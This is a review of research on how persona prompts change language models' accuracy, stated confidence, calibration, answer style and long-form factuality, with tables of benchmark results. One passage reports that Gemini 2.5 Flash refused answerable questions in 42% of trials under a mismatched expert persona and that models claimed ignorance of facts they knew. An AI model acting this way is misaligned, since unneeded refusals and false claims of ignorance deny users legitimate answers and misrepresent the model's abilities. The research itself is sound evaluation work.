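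The first set was GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of these right, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access get 34%. The second was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The twelve prompts were a baseline, "world-class" experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child and a toddler. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

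On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the "young child" prompt, which raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model. Dozens of comparisons can also be expected to produce an occasional odd result.

On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved accuracy in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. In the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, all five expert personas raised accuracy, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). Five gains are stronger evidence than one, but they are not independent, because the personas were tested on the same questions and differed mainly in the name of the field. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same family, showed no significant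 gain.

Matching the expert to the question did not help either. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona did significantly better than the baseline, whether its field was the question's own, a neighbouring one (mathematics for a physics question) or an unrelated one (economics for a physics question).

A persona that did not match the question could do harm by making the model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to act as an expert in another field, it declined to answer in 10.56 of 25 trials on average, or 42%, and typically explained that it lacked the expertise. It treated the role as a limit on what it should answer, although it had not lost any knowledge. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports a similar effect when the prompt described the user instead of the model. In 868 of 2,000 examples where a user description that did not fit the topic changed whether the answer was correct, the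 model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description.

Two features of the Wharton test limit what its null result can show. First, it repeated each question 25 times, which makes the score on each question more precise but doesn't add questions. The confidence intervals above are still 11 to 14 points wide, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of two or three points. Second, the baseline already included a flattering description of the model's abilities. All runs used the standard GPQA system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," so the test measured only what expert personas add to that description.

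### Losses from expert and random personas

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reported in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas reliably lower accuracy. They used the ExpertPrompting template to generate twelve personas, each in three lengths. The mathematician persona, for example, ranged from "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens on double-checking every operation. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, because it is the only model in the main results with a baseline that high.

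Hu and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all twelve personas, regardless of subject, which they call "random prompting". Most studies lack this control.

| Model | No persona | Average of all personas | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
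| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Across the five models, the matched expert persona lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 points and the mixture of personas lowered it by 9.3. The drops were nearly equal, so the loss has little to do with expertise.

The "expert" results include two of MMLU's four subject groups, social sciences and "other", for which the researchers had no expert persona and used a "helpful assistant" description instead. Qwen2.5-7B's entire loss in the table comes from those two groups. It scored exactly the same with the science and humanities experts as without them (68.3% and 63.6%), although the paper's text reports losses in all four groups. Llama-3.1-8B, however, lost about 14 points with each of these two expert personas. In social sciences, with the "helpful assistant" description, it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

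A model that had failed to recall some facts would not normally do worse than chance, so the scoring method may explain the result. The researchers took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. A long description before the question could make one letter more probable regardless of the content, which would lower the score even if the model could still have written the right answer.

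Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a persona switches the model into following instructions, at the expense of recalling facts. They present this as a possible explanation and don't test it. The smaller loss from shorter personas is consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that adding more text disrupts the model more.

The gains in the paper's title come from other kinds of task. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests, a model judge (Qwen3-32B) scored answers from 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues report that expert personas improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing, extracting information from a text (+0.65), and science and technology (+0.60). The judge's criteria include depth and clarity as well as accuracy, and they say that the science persona adds no facts but steers the model towards a structure that the judge scores highly.

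These gains are also fragile. Each category has only ten requests. The main results table lists Qwen2.5-7B's gain for extraction as 0.20, not 0.65. Mistral-7B's scores fell in all eight categories.

Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system that uses a persona only where it seems to help. The model generates requests suited to each persona, answers them with and without it, and compares the two answers in both orders. If the persona answer wins both times, it becomes training data for an adapter, a small set of additional weights that reproduces the persona's style without the prompt. A gate switches the adapter on or off for each new request. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 71.7%. PRISM preserved accuracy mainly by leaving the persona out, since the gate used the adapter on only about 6% of MMLU questions.

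An earlier version of the system shows how a judge can score answers on style instead of correctness. When Mistral-7B graded its own answers one at a time, it rated the answer written with the mathematician persona higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on the mathematics part of MT-Bench, the separate judge gave Mistral 9.05 without that persona and 6.10 with it. Hu and colleagues conclude that Mistral gave the persona answers higher scores because they were long and step-by-step, so they switched to comparing answers side by side.

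### Evidence that expert personas can help

*Principled Personas* contains the most careful evidence on the other side. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tasks with checkable answers. Some personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". Another model wrote the rest for each question at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

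Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The researchers counted "no difference" as a success because they were testing whether expert personas at least do no harm. Improvement was less common. The best result was for Llama-3.1-70B, where experts with the middle level of specialisation improved accuracy on 37% of tasks and reduced it on none. For Gemma-2-27B, the most specialised experts reduced accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

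Across all models and tasks, the two more specialised kinds of expert persona produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, while broad and fixed expert personas did not. Each step up in specialisation raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and each step closer to the question's field raised it by 0.2 points.

The question-specific personas may help because of any hints they contain rather than the role they assign, since the model that writes them has read the question. For example, "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the part of physics to apply. One of the sample personas that the researchers gave the persona-writing model even includes an instruction for doing the task. The task is to answer from a passage that conflicts with the facts, and the sample describes an expert in using the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". A fair test of the role would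 compare the persona with the same hint given without it, but the study did not include that comparison.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried personas that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green". Accuracy sometimes fell by almost 30 points. This measure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, so it overstates the effect of a typical one, but irrelevant details also reduced accuracy significantly on average. Even for Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, colours had a significant effect on 59% of tasks.

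*Scientific Agents* (2026) compared a detailed profile of a matching scientific profession with other additions to the prompt on nine science benchmarks. The matched profile changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points from the baseline (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). It scored 0.5 points below a one-sentence persona, 0.9 below a general guide to rigorous work and 0.3 below a profile from an unrelated field. The interval is much narrower than those in the Wharton test and suggests that any average gain on these benchmarks would be small. The largest single loss was 2.2 points, on medical questions, but whether it was statistically significant depended on how the researchers grouped the questions.

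The largest claimed gains are in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which reports 12–44% higher accuracy across 20 models and seven benchmarks. Its prompts combine a role with an instruction to reason step by step, which can produce large gains on its own, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the role. The paper also cites earlier work in which "helpful mathematician" prompts, combined with step-by-step reasoning, didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

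### Emergency roles and medical triage

Personas had much larger effects on a clinical decision than on most factual questions. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical language models whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The test included 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or a related temporary blockage, and 201 routine cases. The personas were an emergency-department physician and nurse, with "a helpful assistant" and no persona as controls.

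The medical roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 in the routine cases. Calibration also improved in the emergency cases, where the expected calibration error fell by about 20 points, and worsened in the routine ones. The researchers calculated this error from the probabilities that the models gave to the three options, so it measures the models' internal confidence rather than any confidence they stated.

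The medical roles made the models choose "emergency" more often, by up to 21 percentage points in one of them, and this change alone could explain all of these results. It raises accuracy where most patients need emergency care and lowers it where most do not. A program with no medical knowledge that sent every patient to the emergency department would be right about all the urgent cases and wrong about all the others. Calibration would also improve in a group where "emergency" is usually right, because moving probability towards that answer brings confidence closer to accuracy.

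The experiment therefore does not show that the persona drew out medical knowledge. Evidence for that would be models getting better at telling urgent from routine cases, making fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other. The shift could still be useful in an emergency department, where sending a stroke patient home is worse than an unnecessary examination. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test a primary-care physician persona, so the losses in routine cases come from a role suited to a different setting.

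Adding a temperament to the role did not control this tendency. The researchers compared a "bold" and a "cautious" emergency physician, and which one chose "emergency" more often depended on the model. In one model, the cautious version chose it in 72% of cases and the bold version in 69%, while in another the bold version chose it slightly more often.

### Why low-knowledge personas have clearer effects

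Personas that imply ignorance lower accuracy more consistently than expert personas raise it. In the Wharton test, o4-mini did worse on GPQA Diamond with the toddler, young child and layperson personas, and GPT-4o did worse with the toddler persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that gained from expert personas on MMLU-Pro, lost accuracy on that benchmark with the toddler and layperson personas. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that average accuracy on MMLU fell with the persona's level of education, from graduate school downwards. In *Principled Personas*, each additional level of education added 0.7 points, although the graduate persona did not fit the pattern.

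One would expect this asymmetry if post-training has already brought a model's answers under a neutral prompt close to its best. Part of the difference also comes from the wording. The Wharton prompts come close to asking for mistakes when they describe a child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a toddler who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) found much smaller losses with plainer roles. It tested school-level identities on three small open models that reason at length before answering. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, were released in 2026.

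| Model | No role | Average under school-level roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 89.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 81.1% |

The models still solved problems far beyond the level of the pupil they were supposed to be. The paper concludes that an ordinary role prompt changes how a model expresses itself without reliably limiting its ability. Reasoning before answering does not fully explain why the models could still solve these problems, since o4-mini also reasons and lost accuracy under all three low-knowledge personas in the Wharton tests. Those tests used different questions, and their prompts described confused people as well as uneducated ones.

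### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers testing different kinds of task. A persona can change a decision that depends on a threshold, such as when to call a case urgent, or the format and tone that a judge scores, and neither change requires new knowledge. On questions with one correct answer, the average effect of a matched expert persona is usually close to zero. Results can also vary by subject within a single kind of test. In *Principled Personas*, expert personas helped or did no harm on history in all models, but harmed or failed to improve results on physics and engineering.

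The effect of role prompts also depends on the model, but studies disagree about whether stronger models benefit more. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports that stronger models tend to gain more, while weaker ones often gain little or get worse. *Principled Personas* reports the same pattern for question-specific experts. Zheng and colleagues found that more of their 162 roles harmed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than the smaller version, and that none made a significant difference to Qwen2.5 with either 7 or 72 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how strongly a model was trained to obey system prompts, which would explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost so much more than Mistral-7B. However, they base this on a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

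Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict results for another, as the two Gemini models in the Wharton test show. That test used models from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have repeated it on the leading models of 2026. The results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 come from small models given school-level roles, so they provide little evidence about whether an expert persona would help a large model.

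The length of a persona is difficult to separate from its content. In the study by Hu and colleagues, longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more, but they also contained more instructions, some asking for short answers and others for thorough ones. A role can reduce accuracy by changing how much a model writes. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that instructions to act as a dialogue assistant significantly lowered reasoning performance in most models, and linked this to their effect on response length. This sensitivity to roles can also help. In the reasoning models that Hu and colleagues tested, almost any persona raised the judged scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the task added little more.

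The form of the answer may matter as much as any of these. If a test compares the probabilities of four letters, the model cannot reason first, and a persona can only shift those probabilities. If the model writes its answer, the persona can also change the reasoning before it. Abdullahi and colleagues measured how often the letter with the highest probability matched the one the model wrote. For some smaller models, agreement fell by about 20 points when the model was given a medical role for routine cases. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same persona.

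Longer answers are not necessarily better, however. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested one question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash, 20 times under each of six prompts. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without a system prompt, the model got it right in none of 20 attempts. An expert-adviser role made its replies longer, with a typical response time of 7.6 seconds instead of 4.6, but the extra text supported the same wrong advice in all 20. When the prompt also set out a structure for reasoning, the model got 17 of 20 right. The role alone may still have a small benefit, because with 20 attempts at one question, a true success rate of up to about 14% could produce no correct answers.

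## Benchmark tests of how personas change confidence, length and depth

Expert personas rarely change accuracy much on questions with one correct answer, but they can change a model's stated confidence, how long its answers are and how technical they sound.

### Asking for confidence apart from the answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU and the PhD-level ones from GPQA. The design follows a 2008 psychology study by Moore and Healy, who found that people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. The paper measures confidence in an unusual way, which affects how to read its results on personas.

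Researchers usually ask a model for an answer and a confidence level in the same reply. Xu and colleagues use separate prompts, a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. In one prompt, they give the model ten questions and ask only for the option letters, which they use to measure its accuracy. In the other, they list the same ten questions and ask the model to estimate, without answering them, how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. An estimate of seven counts as 70% confidence.

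The table compares the two ways of asking for four of the nine question sets, all with GPT-4o.

| Questions | Accuracy, joint request | Accuracy, separate requests | ECE, joint request | ECE, separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 94.8% | 94.5% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| College chemistry | 59.0% | 57.0% | 31.1 | 21.0 |
| PhD-level physics | 43.3% | 41.1% | 43.4 | 21.1 |
| PhD-level chemistry | 35.0% | 37.8% | 48.5 | 16.1 |

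Separating the requests cut the calibration error most on the hardest questions, where GPT-4o had been most overconfident. Over all nine sets, GPT-4o's average error fell from 23.2 to 13.2 points, about 43%. The paper reports a fall of 58.4%, but its summary column appears to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. On easy questions, the method can make calibration worse. Llama-3-70B answered about 90% of the college biology questions correctly under both methods, but its error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because its confidence was now too low.

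Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 open questions from NQ-open, a set based on Google searches, and 100 from SimpleQA. On NQ-open, its average confidence was already close to its 74% accuracy, and separating the requests lowered it only from 77.2% to 75.0%. The drop was much larger on SimpleQA.

| Request | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 31% | 87% |
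| Ten answers, plus an estimate of how many are right | 36% | 78% |
| Estimate in a separate request, without answers | 36% | 25% |

The lower two rows are the cleaner comparison because the model is asked to estimate a total in both. Accuracy is the same, but average confidence is 53 points lower when the model does not answer in the same reply. Accuracy in the top row is lower by five questions, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues ran eight tasks with and without a request for confidence and found that the request did not change accuracy.

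The separate estimate of 25% is still 11 points below the accuracy. The paper reports an ECE of 6 for it, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so either the ECE or one of the averages must be wrong. If the model received the questions in groups of ten, as in the main experiment, the 25% is an average of only ten estimates.

An estimate for ten questions at once also does not show which of the ten answers are wrong, so it is little help to someone who has asked one question. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

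### Expert and layman personas

Xu and colleagues then used separate requests to compare three roles: an "expert" in the subject, a "layman" and a "randomly chosen person". They summarised the results with an overplacement score, where $C$ is confidence and $A$ is accuracy:

$$\text{score} = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Suppose that a model gets 60% of questions right with or without a role. It predicts 70% for itself, 90% for an expert and 40% for a layman. The expert's score is (90 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 20 points, and the layman's is (40 − 60) − (70 − 60) = −30 points. When accuracy does not change, the accuracy terms cancel, leaving the difference in confidence. A positive score means that the model overestimates the role's accuracy more than its own. Psychologists normally use "overplacement" differently, for people who overrate themselves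 compared with others.

All three models had clearly positive scores for the expert and negative ones for the layman. For the randomly chosen person, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B had negative scores, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates were fairly balanced. Xu and colleagues describe accuracy as "relatively consistent" across the roles, but each set had at most a few hundred questions, so accuracy could still differ by a few points between roles.

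The result is harder to interpret because the prompts for accuracy and confidence were worded differently. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model that it was the expert or the layman. To measure confidence, they described a person called A as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer correctly, so the confidence figure is the model's estimate of another person's score.

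It is sensible to expect a physicist to answer more physics questions correctly than a layman. On GPQA, people with PhDs in the field score much higher than skilled non-experts. The forecast becomes an error only when the researchers compare it with the accuracy of the model playing that role, which knows no more as an expert than as a layman. The experiment shows that the word "expert" can raise a model's estimate of how many answers will be right, but it is weaker evidence that a model speaking as an expert would report more confidence in its own answers.

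The researchers' test of demographic personas comes closer to that situation, because the prompt told the model it was a person of a given race, gender and age group and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Accuracy again changed little. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores under every demographic persona. Both were less confident with female personas than with male ones, and less confident with personas aged 18–24 or over 55 than with those in between. The paper is inconsistent about Asian personas, which are more confident than the others according to its introduction but among the most underconfident according to its results.

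GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied between these groups, although its forecasts for experts and laymen differed clearly. This may be because expertise is a good basis for predicting a physics score, while race, gender and age are not. The change from a forecast about A to an estimate about "you" could also explain the difference, and the experiments do not test these explanations separately.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, a paper on training models to state calibrated confidence, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) report observing that the role given to a model affected its stated confidence. They therefore kept the system prompt neutral and avoided roles such as "expert". Their prompts asked for an answer and a rating of that answer from 0 to 10. They give no figures for the effect and do not say whether the expert role raised or lowered the ratings.

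### Confident and cautious personas

In an earlier experiment, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) described the model's temperament instead of its expertise and found almost no effect. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, they put either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" before a prompt that asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT to reason step by step, answer, and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

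| Persona | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.274 | 0.568 |
| Cautious | 0.281 | 0.595 |

The two sets of confidence values looked similar, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the personas did not significantly affect accuracy, calibration or discrimination. The cautious persona had a slightly higher calibration error, although making an overconfident model more modest should lower that error. Xiong and colleagues compared the personas only with each other, not with a neutral prompt.

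The confident persona had little room to raise the model's stated confidence. Accuracy under that persona was 71%, so an ECE of 0.274 implies an average stated confidence of about 98% if the model was overconfident throughout. The cautious persona's result is more informative, because it had plenty of room to lower stated confidence and did not.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Xu and colleagues found a large effect and Xiong and colleagues found almost none. One is that "expert" and "layman" suggest how many questions someone will get right, while "cautious" could describe an expert or a layman. The triage study by Abdullahi and colleagues also found no consistent difference between bold and cautious physicians.

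The two experiments also differ in what text the model can draw on when it gives the number. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the model had just written its reasoning and an answer, which may have outweighed a short description at the start of the prompt. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it had only the questions and the description of A.

The models and the wording of the requests differed too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several ways of asking for confidence, such as a value from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, and found that stated confidence changed with the wording. The values were more stable in larger models. An experiment that gave one model all four roles and asked about each in both ways could separate these explanations.

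The results of Xiong and colleagues also include the reverse case, in which a prompt changed accuracy but barely changed stated confidence. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80.3% and lowered ECE from 66 to 10 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94% before and 90% after, so calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose. But AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so the confidence values became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

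### Direct instructions about confidence and tone

A prompt can also tell the model how confident to be without giving it a persona. *SteerConf* (2025) describes a method that asks each question at five levels, from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces four of that method's instructions. The strongest tells the model to "tend to give high confidence on almost all of the answers", and the opposite instruction asks for low confidence on almost all of them.

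A model that follows these instructions changes its confidence scores whether or not its answers are right, so any single score is of little use. *SteerConf* therefore combines the average confidence across the five levels with measures of how much the confidence varies and how well the answers agree. It treats steady confidence and consistent answers as signs that the answer is reliable. It needs an answer at every level because the instructions can change the answer as well as the score.

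Assertiveness is harder to control than a number, because models differ in how often they hedge and a hedge can take many forms. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models that weren't asked to hedge still hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Most of the wrong answers were plain statements, and only 2.1% were explicitly assertive.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, although hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUC 0.56). Roughly one answer in six was hedged, which implies that about 44% of all answers were wrong. If an instruction removed every hedge without changing the answers, readers would have only that overall error rate and could no longer use the hedges to see which answers were more likely to be wrong.

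The models also rarely acknowledged when a question lacked context. Some prompts didn't specify what they referred to, like "Who won the election?" with no indication of which election. When the models answered such prompts, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, but they stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). They hedged wrong answers to these prompts about as often as wrong answers to complete prompts.

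An instruction to sound confident can include rules meant to protect the content of the answer. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on training models to adopt a chosen style, uses an instruction for a "confident" solution that is decisive and avoids words such as "maybe". The instruction also forbids unsupported facts and exaggerated certainty, and requires the model to preserve the correct final answer. This is much more specific than "You are a confident GPT". However, a model that does not have the correct answer cannot preserve it, and may still follow the instruction to sound decisive.

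*VSPO* also contains a prompt for rewriting a finished solution in a cautious style. Because the answer is written before the tone changes, accuracy should stay constant in an experiment if the model changes only the tone.

Models often change how certain a text sounds, even when the task is to preserve its meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied how models rewrite and summarise scientific and medical text. It used a language model to rate the certainty of each version, after checking that the model's ratings agreed with those of groups of people. Expressed certainty changed meaningfully in up to 75% of outputs. When rewriting, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Instructions in the prompt reduced these changes but did not eliminate them.

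In a medical summary, a change of tone can be a factual error because uncertainty is part of the finding. If a trial found weak evidence that a drug reduces pain, changing "the drug may reduce pain" to "the drug reduces pain" misreports the result. By contrast, changing "possibly Wout Weghorst" to "Wout Weghorst" leaves the named player unchanged. A test that checks only names, dates or option letters would miss errors like the one in the drug example.

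### Depth and clarity in open answers

Multiple-choice tests also show little about how a persona changes an explanation. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a persona, with a general expert persona such as "You are an expert economist", and with longer role prompts from a collection of 38. The best version of this last method searched for the role prompts closest in meaning to the question, then used another model, Gemini Flash, to pick one.

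Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers on six five-point scales without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Score | No persona | General expert persona | Role prompt picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
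| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |
| Published average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The general expert persona raised depth by 0.185 points and lowered clarity by 0.180. These changes almost cancel, so the average fell by only 0.017, which makes the persona look as if it had almost no effect. (The published averages are slightly higher than plain means of the six scores, but the difference between the two prompts is similar either way.) Accuracy fell by 0.002, so the judge rated the expert answers as deeper but not more accurate.

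Picking a role prompt for each question produced larger changes in the same directions. Depth rose by 0.285 points, about half a standard deviation, and clarity fell by 0.346. Part of the gain in depth may reflect the instructions in the prompts, which Xiao and colleagues wrote to encourage professional terminology and a specialist's framing.

### Advice and explanation

The effect on the average score depended on the type of question. Advisory questions ask for guidance, such as whether to worry about chest pain that has lasted three days. Conceptual questions ask for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation.

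| Type of question | No persona | General expert persona | Role prompt picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory (850) | 4.376 | 4.387 | 4.403 |
| Conceptual (284) | 4.435 | 4.330 | 4.319 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain on advisory questions to the specialist's role, which encourages a model to include what a good adviser would. Someone with chest pain, for example, benefits from hearing which signs are dangerous, what remains uncertain and when to seek help. But someone who asks about interest rates mainly needs a clear chain of cause and effect, which extra terms and qualifications can obscure.

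The gain is very small, though. The general expert persona raised scores by 0.011 points on advisory questions and lowered them by 0.105 on conceptual ones. The picked role prompts raised the average from 4.394 to 4.457 in medicine and from 4.389 to 4.445 in psychology. In the other four fields, answers without a persona had the highest average.

Xiao and colleagues read through the answers and found that those written with the longer role prompts often contained more caveats, as well as more specialist terms and structured recommendations. An expert voice may therefore not be a more assertive one. Cardiologists, for example, warn patients about what a description of symptoms cannot settle. Safety scores rose with the longer prompts, which fits this reading, but fell slightly with the general expert persona, so the word "expert" alone did not bring the same caution.

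In the football example, the analyst persona made a wrong answer longer and more assured, but a medical persona might make one longer and more hedged. Either answer could look more expert than a one-line reply, so researchers need to measure assertiveness and detail separately.

### What a model judge can measure

One model judge produced all the scores in this study. It had no reference answers like those in SimpleQA, so its accuracy score reflects only whether an answer looked correct to it. If the judge misses an error in one version of an answer, it may also miss it in the other, and the scores could then fail to show a real difference in accuracy.

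When scoring depth, a judge may also treat technical terms as evidence of expertise, as the automatic judges and reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues tended to do. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour length, structure and professional vocabulary. A higher depth score therefore shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers as more expert, but not whether they contained more useful knowledge.

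However, the judge gave the same expert-style answers lower clarity scores, so it did not simply reward expert style on every scale. The gain in depth and the loss of clarity are more believable together than either would be alone. Human ratings of a sample of answers would show whether readers notice both changes. The researchers wrote their own questions and tested only one answering model, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use.

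### Length as a separate effect

The selected role prompts made answers substantially longer, so length alone may explain some of the other effects. To investigate this, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared answers to the same requests with and without a persona. Personas lengthened answers most in Qwen models and much less in Gemini, Claude and GPT models.

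The personas also made models worse at meeting specific requirements in a request. In an analysis of about 33,000 such requirements, the odds of meeting one with a persona were 0.124 times the odds without it. At that ratio, a model that met 90% of requirements without a persona would meet about 53% with one. Adjusting for answer length changed the ratio only to 0.127, and the loss also appeared in the models whose answers grew little, so longer answers explain almost none of it.

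The result for fabrication was different. In the Qwen models, answers with a persona scored worse on avoiding invented content, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for length. The persona may still have increased fabrication, because it made the answers longer and the invented content may be in the added text.

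## Claim-by-claim checks of long and detailed answers

Researchers split a long answer into individual claims and check each one to find how many errors it contains and where they are. A single verdict on the whole text would be the same for a biography with a wrong date as for one that is mostly invented.

### Precision and recall

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method for checking long answers claim by claim in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and a second group checked every fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

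The result is precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023. A model can raise its precision by writing less, so a fuller evaluation also measures recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference facts covered}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

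Measuring recall requires deciding what an answer should contain. LongFact, a 2024 benchmark with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, uses the median number of facts that a group of models produced as its target. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that this target depends on the models' behaviour. They retrieve documents about each question, extract the facts, and have a language model rate how relevant and central each one is. Omitting an important fact from an answer then lowers its score more than omitting a minor one.

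An unsupported claim is not always false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in answers from Perplexity, a search-based product. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. Seven claims conflicted with the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something it would be expected to include if the claim were true. Annotators had marked three others by mistake.

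The choice of evidence can greatly change a score. Jafari and colleagues found support in their retrieved documents for only 38.6% of GPT-4o-mini's claims on LongFact prompts. OpenAI used a checker that could browse the web and found errors in about 1% of the larger GPT-4o's claims on prompts from the same benchmark. The difference between the two models is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Precision scores are therefore most useful for comparing answers within one study.

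### How recent models score

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in each answer and check them online in batches of ten. The table gives the share of wrong claims from two of the card's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects such as people and places | FActScore biographies |
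|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3, no browsing | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 thinking, no browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3, browsing | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 thinking, browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

On these prompts, about 99% of the claims by GPT-5 thinking were right when it could browse. Without browsing, o3, which reasons before answering, made several times as many errors as the older GPT-4o. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. In a separate check on ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI reports that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, but with error rates near 1%, even a few grading mistakes would noticeably change the measured rate.

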